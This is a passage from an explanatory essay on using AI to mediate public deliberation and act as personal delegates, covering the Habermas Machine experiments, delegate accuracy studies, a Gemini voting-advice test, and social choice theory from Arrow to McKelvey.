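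5. Each participant criticises the winner in private. The system drafts new statements that take the criticisms into account, and the participants vote again.
6. They choose between the original winner and the revised one.

A round takes about 15 minutes, and the experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one experiment, a randomly chosen member of each of 75 groups acted as a human mediator. These mediators had some training and were promised a bonus if the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time. That is a clear but modest lead over amateurs, and the experiment had no round of criticism.

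In three further sets of groups, between 64% and 68% of participants preferred the statement revised in response to criticism over the original. This could have been because people like whatever they see last, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which participants wrote criticisms and then compared statements that used them with statements that ignored them. Participants still preferred the statements that used their criticisms.

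Opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, and it rose by about eight points. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge. Statements by human mediators seem to have had a similar effect when they beat the AI's, so the effect may come more from mediation than from the AI.

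Minorities kept some influence. They made up 29% of a group on average, and an analysis of the wording gave their opinions a weight of 0.29 in the original statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But people who changed their minds moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

Over three weeks, 200 people representative of the British population discussed nine questions. On five of them, separate groups shifted in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. The same system wrote every group's statements, so a slant in its wording could have caused a shared shift, but the researchers found no link between the slant of the statements and the direction in which opinion moved.

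*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, January 2026) assessed what the system still lacked. Each part can be unfair. The drafting model may never write the compromise that a minority would choose, and the original system's only step to ensure variety was removing exact duplicates. The predicting model may misread people who write in non-standard English, which has the same effect as giving them a confusing ballot. The voting rule then determines how much a minority's rankings count. The paper suggests letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings.

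The experiments also used groups of at most five people. To include 1,000 people, Tessler and colleagues propose a hierarchy in which 100 tables of ten each agree on a statement, ten clusters of tables combine those statements, and a final round combines the clusters' results. Participants could inspect the statements at every level, but it is unclear whether they would still agree with the final statement after three rounds of condensing.

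### Majorities and vetoes

The Habermas Machine counts rankings with the Schulze method, which elects any option that beats every other one head to head. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) objects that this lets a bare majority override everyone else. In the experiments, minorities had influence on average, but the rule doesn't guarantee it for any particular group.

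If a seventh resident joins the town and rates the three statements 6, 0 and 3, "Clear cars from the centre" now beats each of the others by four votes to three. The Schulze method would choose it as the group's common ground, even though three residents rate it 1 or 0.

Chooi and colleagues propose using the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It lets each group block statements in proportion to the group's size. A group *T* of the *n* participants can block a statement if the alternatives that all its members prefer to that statement make up more than 1 − |*T*|/*n* of the total. So 30% of the participants can block a statement if they agree that more than 70% of the alternatives are better. The core consists of the statements that no group can block.

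In the town, residents 4, 5 and 6 are three-sevenths of the group, so they can block a statement if they all prefer more than four-sevenths of the alternatives to it. They can block clearing cars because they prefer the other two of the three statements to it. The other four residents can block "keep the parking" in the same way. Neither camp can block "study it further", because each prefers only one of the three statements to it.

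When a model can write any number of statements, the shares depend on which ones it tends to produce. If nine out of ten drafts were versions of "clear cars", the four residents who like that idea could block further study, while the other three could no longer block clearing cars. The choice of model or instructions could therefore decide the result. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters would have to find the source of the drafts broadly acceptable, and prove that a sample of drafts and voters is enough to find a statement in or near the core. In simulations with invented voters, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements far outside the core. Language models that wrote a common-ground statement directly usually did well, but they did much worse when the researchers had not fitted them to the population.

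*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes another way to protect minorities. It builds fairness into the text as the model writes, by treating the choice of each word as a collective decision.

### Whether vague wording buys the agreement

A statement can win support by leaving out whatever people disagree about. All seven residents might endorse "a fair balance between drivers and pedestrians" even if some expect the car park to close and others expect it to stay. In early tests for the abortion trial, GPT-4o sometimes produced such statements, taking no position and calling abortion "a sensitive and controversial topic that evokes strong emotions". Fish and colleagues wrote a filter to remove them, but no statement in the final trial triggered it.

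Balanced justified representation also favours specific statements. Suppose each of two people has a specific statement that she rates at 3 and the other rates at 0, and there are two bland statements that both rate at 2. Several standard fairness conditions add up each person's ratings across the slate, so they favour the bland pair, which gives each person 4 points instead of 3. Balanced justified representation matches each person to one statement, so it selects the specific pair. A search for one consensus text can't avoid blandness this way, because the same words have to suit everybody.

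A separate panel of 155 people judged the Habermas Machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', so people did not prefer them for being vaguer. But the mediators were also trying to please the whole group, and both kinds of statement could have avoided the difficult points. Participants also answered the underlying question, such as whether taxes are too high, before and after the discussion, and their answers moved closer together. This is stronger evidence, because an empty group statement would probably not have had that effect. Still, people who agree that taxes are too high can disagree about which ones to cut.

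A statement written for five people also has fewer disagreements to gloss over than one written for five thousand. Tessler and colleagues warned in 2026 that running the system on large groups and optimising for endorsement "might lead to short, bland statements". Measuring specificity as well as support may solve this. *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) measures both in a tool that teaches students to draft policies with broad appeal. The tool predicts how 90 interviewees would react to each draft, and the researchers separately grade how specific the draft is, how well it justifies itself and whether it acknowledges other views. Experiments with AI delegates have since measured a trade-off between representative and actionable statements.

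Organisers could also test a statement by asking people from both camps what it would require, for instance whether a particular street would close to cars. If the two camps still give different answers, the wording has only hidden their disagreement.

Even a precise consensus may be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the scholar Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. On this view, people can deliberate well and still disagree, and a system that rewards agreement may end the argument too early.

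### One text or several

A slate and a consensus statement can each leave out information that the other includes. Suppose a model writes a fourth option for the original six residents, "close the centre to cars at weekends only", and all six rate it 4. Its ratings total 24, against 18 for each of the others, and nobody dislikes it. The greedy process would still leave it off the slate, because its third-highest rating is 4, while each of the two partisan statements has a third-highest rating of 5. A council that read only the slate would learn about both camps but not about the policy that might satisfy them, and one that read only the consensus statement would not learn that the town is evenly split and that every resident preferred another option.

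The slate also leaves the decision to the council, which can't both clear the cars and keep the parking. The slate describes opinion, much as a good poll would, and each statement's support from half the residents is no reason to adopt either. Boehmer and colleagues say that their work should at most inform decisions. The consensus statement is closer to something a council could adopt, but Tessler and colleagues also treat their system's output as a proposal for people to criticise, amend and then approve or reject. Lazar and Manuali (2024) go further in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*. They would keep language models out of formal decisions altogether, but welcome the models' help with informal public debate.

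In practice, AI could write the options and people could vote on them. The weekend closure could go on the ballot beside the two partisan statements, and residents could add their own statements. Fish and colleagues suggest a similar check on the slate. Participants would vote on one another's statements alongside the generated ones, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement revealed a group that the slate failed to represent. Bad statements from the model could still waste people's time, but the organisers would reject an unrepresentative slate as long as someone had submitted a better statement.

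## AI delegates that speak and vote for one person

The residents in the town-centre example could rank three statements in a few minutes, but most would soon stop if the council asked them to do this every week on every subject. An AI delegate is an AI agent that speaks, ranks or votes for one identified person, so that she can have a say in decisions she has no time for. Many of those decisions will concern questions she has never considered, so the case for replacing ballots needs its fifth premise, that a model can stand in for a person.

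*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of a personal AI delegate from proposals made in 2005 and 2007 to the physicist César Hidalgo's "augmented democracy" of 2019, in which every citizen has a digital twin that takes part in politics for her. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tested part of this idea in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* by training six language models on data about people's policy preferences. They reported predictions of individual choices, as does *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, and found that adding the models' predictions to a random sample of citizens gave a better estimate of the whole population's preferences than the sample alone. Better population estimates are useful for polling, but a delegate needs to predict the preferences of the particular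 citizen it represents.

### Three ways to test a delegate

Suppose Ana sits on a five-member housing committee that votes on ten proposals. On nine of them, the other four members split 4–0 or 3–1, so her vote can't change the result. On the tenth, they split 2–2. If an AI delegate votes as she would on the nine but not on the tenth, it matches her votes 90% of the time but changes the only result that depended on her. A delegate that voted at random on the nine and as she would on the tenth would match her only about 55% of the time on average, yet produce the same ten results as Ana herself.

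There are therefore three different tests of a delegate: whether it predicts a person's answers, whether it reaches the outcome she would have reached, and whether she accepts it once she has seen what it did. Ana might well dismiss the coin-tossing delegate, whose votes her colleagues can see, even though it never gave her a worse outcome.

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue for judging delegates by outcomes. Word-for-word imitation asks too much, because a delegate that puts Ana's objection in different words may serve her just as well. It also asks too little, because small differences can grow over several rounds of discussion. Their measure compares what participants can expect from the process with and without delegates:

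gap = max over *τ* and *Q* of *L*( E[*Q*(*ω*)] with the real people, E[*Q*(*ω*)] with delegates ).

Here *τ* is the decision procedure, *ω* is the outcome it produces, *Q* gives each participant's payoff from that outcome, and *L* measures how far apart the two sets of payoffs are. A perfect delegate has a gap of zero. Taking the maximum over procedures makes the test strict, because a delegate can do well under one procedure and badly under another. If it knows Ana's favourite option but can't order the rest, it will vote as she would when everyone ticks one option, but it may lose her the result under a Borda count, which uses the full ranking.

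Jarrett and colleagues tried this on transcripts from the Habermas Machine. Each delegate read the opinion that a real participant had written on a question, then wrote only the participant's criticism of the machine's draft statement. In one case, a participant supported a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The smaller of two trained models wrote a response that expressed agreement with the draft and described it as capturing the nuances well. The larger model's response also expressed agreement, but included a warning that people might leave.

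The researchers then had the machine revise its drafts using the delegates' criticisms, and a separate model estimated how much each participant would agree with the result. Untrained delegates lowered the estimated agreement significantly, but trained delegates lowered it little or not at all, even when they replaced the whole group.

These delegates had an easy task because the person had already said what she thought. Replacing a single participant's criticism made only a modest difference to the statement, whichever model wrote the substitute. Jarrett and colleagues attribute this to the machine's tendency to disregard outlying criticisms. A delegate can therefore pass the outcome test because the person it represents had little influence to begin with. No participant judged the results, although the researchers call human endorsement the most solid ground for any claim to represent someone.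 They built their delegates to simulate procedures before real use, not to replace people in them.

### Predicting one person's answers

In the best-known attempt to predict individuals' answers, an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on topics from their childhoods to their views on current issues. A language model read each transcript and answered survey questions as that person. The first version of the study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, reported that the model predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

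That figure makes the agents look better than they were, because a guess that ignores the individual also scores well on this scale. The current version of the paper, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), repeats the test with the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 and compares several kinds of information. The questions come from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and the model was never given the answer it had to predict.

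| Basis for the prediction | Answers that match the person's |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Demographics, such as age, gender and race | 60.4% |
| A short paragraph the person wrote about herself | 59.7% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Her answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8% |
| Her own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

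Dividing 69.4 by 79.5 gives 87%, close to the original figure, but predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75% on the same scale. A fairer measure is how much each method closes the 20.2-point gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency. The interview closes half of the gap, the interview and survey together close two-thirds, and demographics close almost none.

The short paragraph did no better than demographics, which matters because few people will sit through a two-hour interview to set up a delegate. But these paragraphs described the writer's background and personality, whereas the paragraphs about Prolific tasks described what the writer wanted from a particular decision. A shorter interview might also be enough. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of a 24-minute interview, accuracy fell only to 67.1%.

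None of this information helped predict what people did with real money. In five economic games about trust, sharing and contributing to a common pot, the model given the most information about people was off by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Assuming everyone would behave like the average participant gave an error of 0.28. When people repeated the games two weeks later, their choices differed from their original ones by 0.21. The simulated players also stayed too close to the choices that earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express better than how they act when something is at stake. Many public decisions, such as how much each household should pay towards a shared drain, resemble these games.

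Digital twins have done worse in other tests. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites 19 studies by Peng and colleagues in which each twin was built from more than 500 of a person's survey answers. The twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with that person's later answers.

Wellyanto and colleagues ran a test closer to the Turing test, which they call the Personal Imitation Game. An interrogator chats by text with two players, one of whom is supposed to be a friend, and has ten minutes to decide which. The AI player imitated the paper's lead author, using 434,085 messages from ten years of his conversations, a personality test and a short autobiography. When the AI competed against a human friend who was also imitating him, interrogators picked the AI as the real person in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed against the lead author himself, they picked him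 in 13 of 20. Either result could easily have occurred by chance, and the study imitated only one person, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since retired.

The friends' explanations are more useful than the scores. The AI copied the author's style, if anything too heavily, with emojis everywhere and the same greeting three times. But when one friend called it incompetent, it let the insult pass, and the friend thought the real author would have pushed back. The instructions to stay on topic may have caused this. For a delegate, failing to object matters more than errors of style, because Ana needs hers to object when she would.

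### Matching the average and matching the person

*Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) distinguishes resembling a particular person from resembling people in general. The life-story experiment by Abdel Haq and colleagues shows how easily prediction studies can confuse the two. Two Americans who chose between the same two lives agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4, with no information about the person whose choice it was predicting, agreed with a randomly chosen person about 68% of the time, not far below the 74% at which people agreed with their own choices four weeks later. The researchers estimate that people split 80/20 on a typical pair, after allowing for careless answers, and that the model picks the majority's choice in 86% to 92% of pairs.

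The researchers gave the model each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then added the respondent's answers to eight questions about matters such as work, money and risk. This information made no meaningful difference. They conclude that they cannot establish whether a model can reveal the preferences of specific individuals.

Suppose that everyone in a town had a delegate that always voted with the majority, and that residents split 80 to 20 on every issue. The delegates would match their residents' views 80% of the time, and every yes-or-no vote would have the same outcome as if the residents had voted themselves, but the count would be 100 to 0. A fifth of the residents is enough to claim one statement on a slate of five, but this fifth would get none because no delegate would report their view. If the same people were in the minority on nearly every issue,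 their delegates would almost always misrepresent them.

To check whether the model was representing individuals, Park and colleagues also ran it with no information about anybody. Answers based on demographics agreed with this generic respondent 75% of the time and with the actual person only 61%. With the interview and survey, the figures were 64% and 73%, so the model had begun to represent the individual. The simulations still tied people's attitudes too closely to their political ideology. The average correlation between the two was 0.26 among the real participants, compared with 0.57 in simulations based on demographics alone and 0.38 in those based on the interview and survey. A parliament of such delegates would be more partisan than the people it represented, and it would make compromises across party lines look rarer than they are.

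### Delegates on a public website

All these studies compared a model's answers with answers that people gave for the research. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where delegates take part in discussions while their owners are away. By May 2026, the site had 159 agents and 140 discussions.

Each delegate interviews its owner and keeps notes on her views in a text file. At intervals she sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those for which it judges its notes sufficient. It writes an opinion for her based on the notes, ranks the group statements other delegates have proposed, and can add one of its own. The site uses the Schulze method to combine the rankings, as the Habermas Machine does, and displays the winning statement.

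Discussions have no fixed end, so new statements keep arriving after delegates have submitted their rankings. The site places each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking. If Ana's delegate ranked four statements A, B, C, D, adding a fifth, E, changes the ranking to A, B, E, C, D. Until the delegate returns and moves E, the site counts Ana as preferring it to C and D, although neither she nor her delegate has considered it.

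Owners can also direct a delegate to a particular discussion, in which case it first interviews them on the topic. Low and colleagues compared opinions based on these interviews with opinions delegates wrote from memory alone, using a standard measure of similarity in meaning on which identical texts score 1. Opinions written from memory had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same discussion, compared with 0.649 for opinions based on a topic interview. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer memories didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

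Only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may hold more unusual views than those who don't. Still, the owners of two-thirds of the delegates in a discussion probably wouldn't all have started with that phrase. Delegates that owners ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as similar (0.747), so switching models may not help.

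The site relies on owners to catch such mistakes. They can edit everything a delegate has written, and a weekly email shows them one of its recent actions, usually the one most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 people whose delegates had submitted an opinion, 8 had revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. Editing a delegate's memory changes only what it writes later, so an owner who finds an error has to track down each earlier opinion that contains it. Low and colleagues point out that this gets harder the more a delegate does for its owner.

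They also compared the site's winning statements with those from nine other methods, asking two AI judges how well each statement represented the delegates and how easily a policymaker could act on it. The site's method produced the most representative statements. A single model told to be specific wrote the most actionable ones, scoring 3.9 and 2.9 out of 5 from the two judges, compared with 2.2 and 1.5 for the site's. This is consistent with the worry that vague wording makes agreement easier, but how much representativeness is lost by being specific is uncertain. One judge rated the specific statements above a standard summary for only 26% of delegates, while the other did so for 87%, nearly as many as for the site's statements. If the second judge's ratings are accurate, a group can have specific statements with little loss of representativeness. The comparison covered only ten discussions,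 and the owners did not judge any of the statements.

### Which delegates get their way

Delegates that represent their owners accurately can still serve them unequally if some argue better than others. Anthis and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, studied this with simulated people. In their first experiment, delegates drafted rules for groups of AI agents working together. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the delegates already agreed. Real committees seldom agree that quickly, and the researchers wanted disagreements that good wording couldn't settle, so they switched to having the delegates divide a budget among four priorities.

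The study measured a delegate's influence by how close the final budget came to the one its owner wanted. The score is 100 minus half the sum of the percentage-point differences between the two budgets. If the owner wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and the group chose 25 percent for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the score is 80.

The researchers randomly varied owners' instructions to their delegates across 5,947 discussions, each between five delegates running on five different models. Delegates had more influence if their owners told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Speaking later in the round, just before another AI agent revised the draft, also increased a delegate's influence. Stating the owner's preferred figures helped, though exaggerated figures helped less than honest ones. Delegates running on Claude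 Opus 5 got budgets closest to their owners' wishes, and those on Mistral Large did worst. Whether a delegate argued with logic or personal stories made no significant difference.

Stubborn and talkative people have an advantage in human meetings too, but they can attend only so many. With delegates, anyone can have theirs be long-winded in every meeting. If everyone did this, the advantage would cancel out and the discussions would just get longer. Until then, people who know to do it or can pay for a better model have the advantage. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each delegate a limited number of turns to use at any point, but they have not tested this.

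### What people thought of being represented

The same researchers recruited 746 Americans to try three ways of setting such a budget, in random order. In direct discussion, participants argued their own case. In the delegate version, an AI interviewed each participant briefly and then argued for them. In the third version, a single AI interviewed participants and wrote the budget without discussion. Participants rated their satisfaction with direct discussion at 7.6 out of 10, with the delegate at 6.9 and with the single AI at 6.1.

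In the direct discussions, each participant talked with four AI agents playing other citizens, and some participants found it hard to keep up. The ratings therefore show that people would rather speak for themselves in a group of AI agents than have an AI delegate speak for them, but not how delegates compare with a public meeting. When the researchers asked participants to imagine discussing the matter with other humans, half preferred that and half preferred a delegate.

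On the ten-point scale, delegates closed just over half the gap between the single AI and direct discussion. On a separate satisfaction questionnaire they closed 68% of the gap, and people rated the delegate procedure about as fair as speaking for themselves. Participants generally agreed that their delegate had represented them accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said. These ratings may not be enough to pass the third test, because judgements of accuracy explained almost none of the remaining gap in satisfaction, so a more accurate delegate might not close it. Some people missed taking part in the discussion. One wrote of having "no agency" after the short interview, and another felt that the delegate had been "steamrolled".

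People whose delegates were less cooperative liked being represented more, relative to speaking for themselves. Owners therefore tend to prefer less cooperative behaviour, which also wins influence, and a company selling delegates would have a strong incentive to supply it. Most participants (80%) were moderately or extremely worried about people manipulating such a system.

### Gemini as a voting adviser

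A more modest use of the same ability is to recommend a party and let the person vote. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* tests Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 6,022 Germans who voted in the 2025 federal election. In a survey, they had rated their positions on taxes and public spending, immigration, and climate policy from 1 to 11, and the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. Gemini received these answers, along with the party each person had voted for, and recommended a party to each person.

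The researchers scored every recommendation by multiplying the distance between the voter's position on each issue and the party's position, as judged by experts, by the issue's importance, then adding up the results. A lower total meant a better match. For example, a voter might be at 6 on taxes, 4 on immigration and 3 on climate, with importance 2, 5 and 4. A party at 5, 6 and 3 scores 2 × 1 + 5 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 12. A party at 8, 4 and 4 scores 2 × 2 + 5 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 8, so it is the better match, although it is further from her on taxes and climate.

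By this measure, just over half the voters would have done better by following Gemini's advice. Just over a third had already voted for the party it recommended, and about 12% would have done worse. The average improvement was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% larger for the least educated than the most educated. Traditional voting-advice websites mainly attract educated people who follow politics, so a chatbot that people already use for other things could reach those who gain most from advice. Voters may have had good reasons for their choices that three issues don't capture, such as a candidate's honesty.

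The formula can also give advice, and no other adviser can do better because advice is scored by that same formula. Gemini made a worse recommendation than the formula for 32% of voters, and its errors favoured some parties over others. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, compared with about 20% for the formula, and the left-wing Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5%. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to voters whom the formula would have matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. German parties normally need 5% of the vote to enter parliament, so Die Linke could lose all its seats if everyone took Gemini's advice.

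The researchers can't say why this happened. News coverage may have made the AfD more prominent in the text Gemini was trained on, or Gemini may place the parties differently from the experts. A voter has no way to notice the slant, because a recommendation to move from one right-wing party to another will look reasonable to her. Someone would have to compare thousands of recommendations to see it. These mistakes also don't cancel out, just as the slant of a single AI interviewer wouldn't.

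### When the delegate is the bottleneck

A delegate can send pages of argument and a ranking of fifty statements instead of a tick, but these can't contain more information about Ana than the delegate had when it started writing. Anything else in them comes from the model. If the delegate knows nothing about her, a hundred fluent words from it convey no information about her wishes, while her own tick between two candidates conveys up to one bit. Anyone can also see that a tick leaves things out, but readers can't tell from a delegate's confident paragraph whether it came from an hour's interview or from a guess about people like her.

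As with a ballot, missing detail matters only if it would have changed the outcome. If Ana has just told her delegate what she thinks about the car park, it can probably vote on the car park for her. If it uses that conversation to vote on school catchment areas, it will mostly vote as a typical resident would. She loses little if her views are typical, but otherwise she would have been better off filling in the ballot herself.

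Schneier and Sanders suggest that the delegate ask Ana when it is unsure. Suppose it faces 100 questions and has a 90% chance of being right on 60 of them and a 50% chance on the other 40. If it votes on all 100 without asking her, it gets 54 + 20 = 74 right on average, which is about the accuracy that Park and colleagues reached with an interview and a survey. If it asks her about the 40 and votes alone on the rest, it gets 94 right on average, and she answers 40 questions instead of 100.

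This works only if the delegate can tell which 40 to ask about. Habermolt's delegates were supposed to join only the discussions where they had enough information about their owners, and they still produced dozens of opinions with the same opening. A safer rule would let the delegate vote without asking Ana only when it can show her a passage where she talked about the subject, regardless of how confident it is.

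Ana may also change her mind. People in the interview study changed their answers to about one question in five after only two weeks, so a delegate working from last year's interview may represent views she no longer holds. Discussion also changes minds. In the budget experiment, participants who spoke for themselves shifted their own allocations by 15.4 percentage points on average, and those with delegates by 13.9. Those participants were following only one discussion. If Ana's delegate attends forty a month, she will read few of them and miss many of the opposing arguments, while the delegate keeps defending her original view. It could show her the best opposing argument and ask again before it votes, but that would take up some of the time it was meant to save.

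## Why fuller information does not settle disagreement

Even if delegates knew their owners perfectly, the argument would still need its sixth premise, that a group can combine detailed preferences into one decision it can defend. The classic reason to doubt this is a theorem the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, which applies even when the group knows everyone's full ranking.

### Arrow's theorem

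Arrow looked for a rule that would turn people's rankings into a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions for such a rule:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings people have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if everybody prefers *x* to *y*, so does the group.
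- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose preferences the group always follows.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how people rank other options makes no difference to whether the group prefers *x* or *y*.

With more than two options, no rule meets all five. Majority votes on pairs of options can form a cycle. The Borda count always produces a ranking, but it violates independence. Suppose one voter ranks four options A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. With four points for first place and one for last, B beats A by 11 to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom of her list, A wins by 10 to 9, although every voter still prefers the same one of the two. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, explains that the Borda count meets a weaker condition, which allows the result to depend also on how many options each voter places between A and B.

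Groups can still make decisions, but every rule has a defect that the losers can point to. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a group that has only its members' rankings must relax the independence of irrelevant alternatives to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes.

Schneier's AI would also know how strongly people feel, but that alone would not let his proposal escape Arrow's theorem. Arrow's rules use only rankings. He built that restriction into his framework, separately from the five conditions, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen replaced the rankings with numerical utilities. His Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999), explains that the five conditions still can't all be met unless we can also compare one person's numbers with another's.

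### Two voters and two scales

Two voters score three options, giving 1 to the best and 0 to the worst. The lower half of the table shows each voter's scores rescaled to add up to 1, as in most research on distortion.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Total** | 1.0 | **1.1** | 0.9 |
| Voter 1, rescaled | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Voter 2, rescaled | 0 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
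| **Total, rescaled** | **0.91** | 0.62 | 0.47 |

Rescaling the scores changes the winner from B to A, but both sets of scores describe the same two people. On either scale, voter 1's gap between A and B is nine times her gap between B and C, so she would accept the same gambles. In List's general form, if *Wᵢ* is person *i*'s utility, then *aᵢWᵢ + bᵢ* contains the same information about her for any *bᵢ* and any positive *aᵢ*, and *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* can differ from person to person. An AI could interview both voters for a year and predict all their choices correctly without finding out which total to use.

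The disagreement is over *w*, the number of units on voter 1's original scale that one unit on voter 2's counts for. A totals 1 and B totals 0.1 + *w*, so B wins whenever *w* is above 0.9. The first calculation sets *w* at 1, and the second sets it at 0.58.

Both ways of scaling also violate independence. Without C, if we scale each voter's original scores for A and B to add up to 1, B wins by 1.09 to 0.91. Adding C, which nobody ranks first, makes A the winner. If we instead give each voter's best option 1 and her worst 0, A and B tie without C, and B wins with it. An AI that writes the options can therefore change the winner by adding another option that loses.

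### Comparing one person with another

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins persuaded many of his colleagues that such comparisons had no scientific basis, because "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Sen thinks this goes too far. Few people would deny that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost, even if nobody can put exact numbers on it. Rough comparisons are often enough to settle a choice. If everyone agrees that *w* is between 1 and 2, B wins whatever its exact value. If they agree only that it is between 0.5 and 2, either A or B could win.

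Adding utilities requires comparing people's gains and losses. Maximin, a rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, picks the option under which the worst-off person does best, so it requires comparing how well off people are. On the original scores, maximin picks B because the lower score is 0.1 under B and 0 under A. But if voter 2 is much richer, and we add 5 to all her scores to reflect this, voter 1 is worse off under both options and maximin picks A, while adding utilities still picks B. Each rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions when it has the comparisons it needs, so a group that knew everything about both voters would still have to choose between the two rules on moral grounds.

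The group also has to decide what to compare. Sen points out that people living in long-term poverty may learn to want little and take pleasure in small things. If a delegate recorded such a person's wishes perfectly, her claim on the group would look weak. Sen would rather compare what people are able to do and be, and Rawls compared their resources. List describes a similar problem with giving everyone's favourite option the same score, which treats someone happy with cheap food the same as someone satisfied only by caviar.

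Grades such as "good" and "poor" are another way to compare people's preferences. If everyone uses the grades in the same way, ranking options by their median grade satisfies versions of all five conditions. Arrow came to see late in life that his framework had left out this possibility. But the problem returns if one voter's "good" means the same as another's "excellent". A single language model could grade everyone's written answers on a common scale, but the model would then be making the comparison between people. If it scores "I'd be devastated" higher than "I'd rather not", its scores may simply favour people who write dramatically.

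Fuller records will also contain wishes about other people's lives. Sen's best-known example involves a prude, a libertine and a scandalous book. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides whether he reads the book, "nobody reads it" beats "the prude reads it", and "the libertine reads it" beats "nobody reads it". But both men prefer the prude reading it to the libertine reading it, so every option loses to another. To avoid this cycle, the group has to limit their freedom, override something they both want, or disregard some of their preferences.

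### Why a longer list can be less stable

Three people have to divide 100 euros by majority vote. A division of (60, 40, 0) loses to (0, 60, 40), because the second and third people both gain. That loses to (40, 0, 60), which loses to (60, 40, 0). Every division loses to some other, because some pair can always gain by taking the third person's share and splitting it. Even an equal split loses to (50, 50, 0).

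When a group votes on how to divide 100 euros, more information wouldn't help, because everyone already knows exactly what the others want. Adding up utilities doesn't help either if a euro is worth the same to each person, since every division then totals 100. A ballot listing only two divisions would produce a clear winner, but it would hide the fact that each division loses to some other.

Longer lists generally make circles more likely. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) modelled people's rankings of a language model's possible answers as partly random, with some answers more popular than others. As the number of answers grows, the chance that one of them beats every other by a majority falls towards zero, and a circle somewhere among them becomes almost certain. With three people, the chance of an overall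 winner falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers, so a hundred times as many answers makes it about ten times smaller. Real preferences are more orderly than this, which makes circles less common. But when a circle does occur, no scoring of the answers can match the majority's preferences, because the highest-scoring answer in the circle loses to another answer in it.

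### Who chooses which options to compare

Political scientists apply the metric model to policies too. A bus plan might have one coordinate for fares and another for frequency, with each voter placed at her ideal plan. If plans differ in only one respect and the number of voters is odd, the middle voter's ideal beats every other plan in a majority vote. With two or more dimensions, there is almost never an unbeatable plan. The economist Charles Plott showed in 1967 how special the conditions for one are. In two dimensions, every line with no more than half the voters' ideals on either side would have to pass through the same point.

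*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proved that when every policy can be beaten by some other in a majority vote, a series of such votes can lead from almost any policy to almost any other. McKelvey noted that someone who controlled the sequence of votes could even reach a policy that everyone likes less than some alternative.

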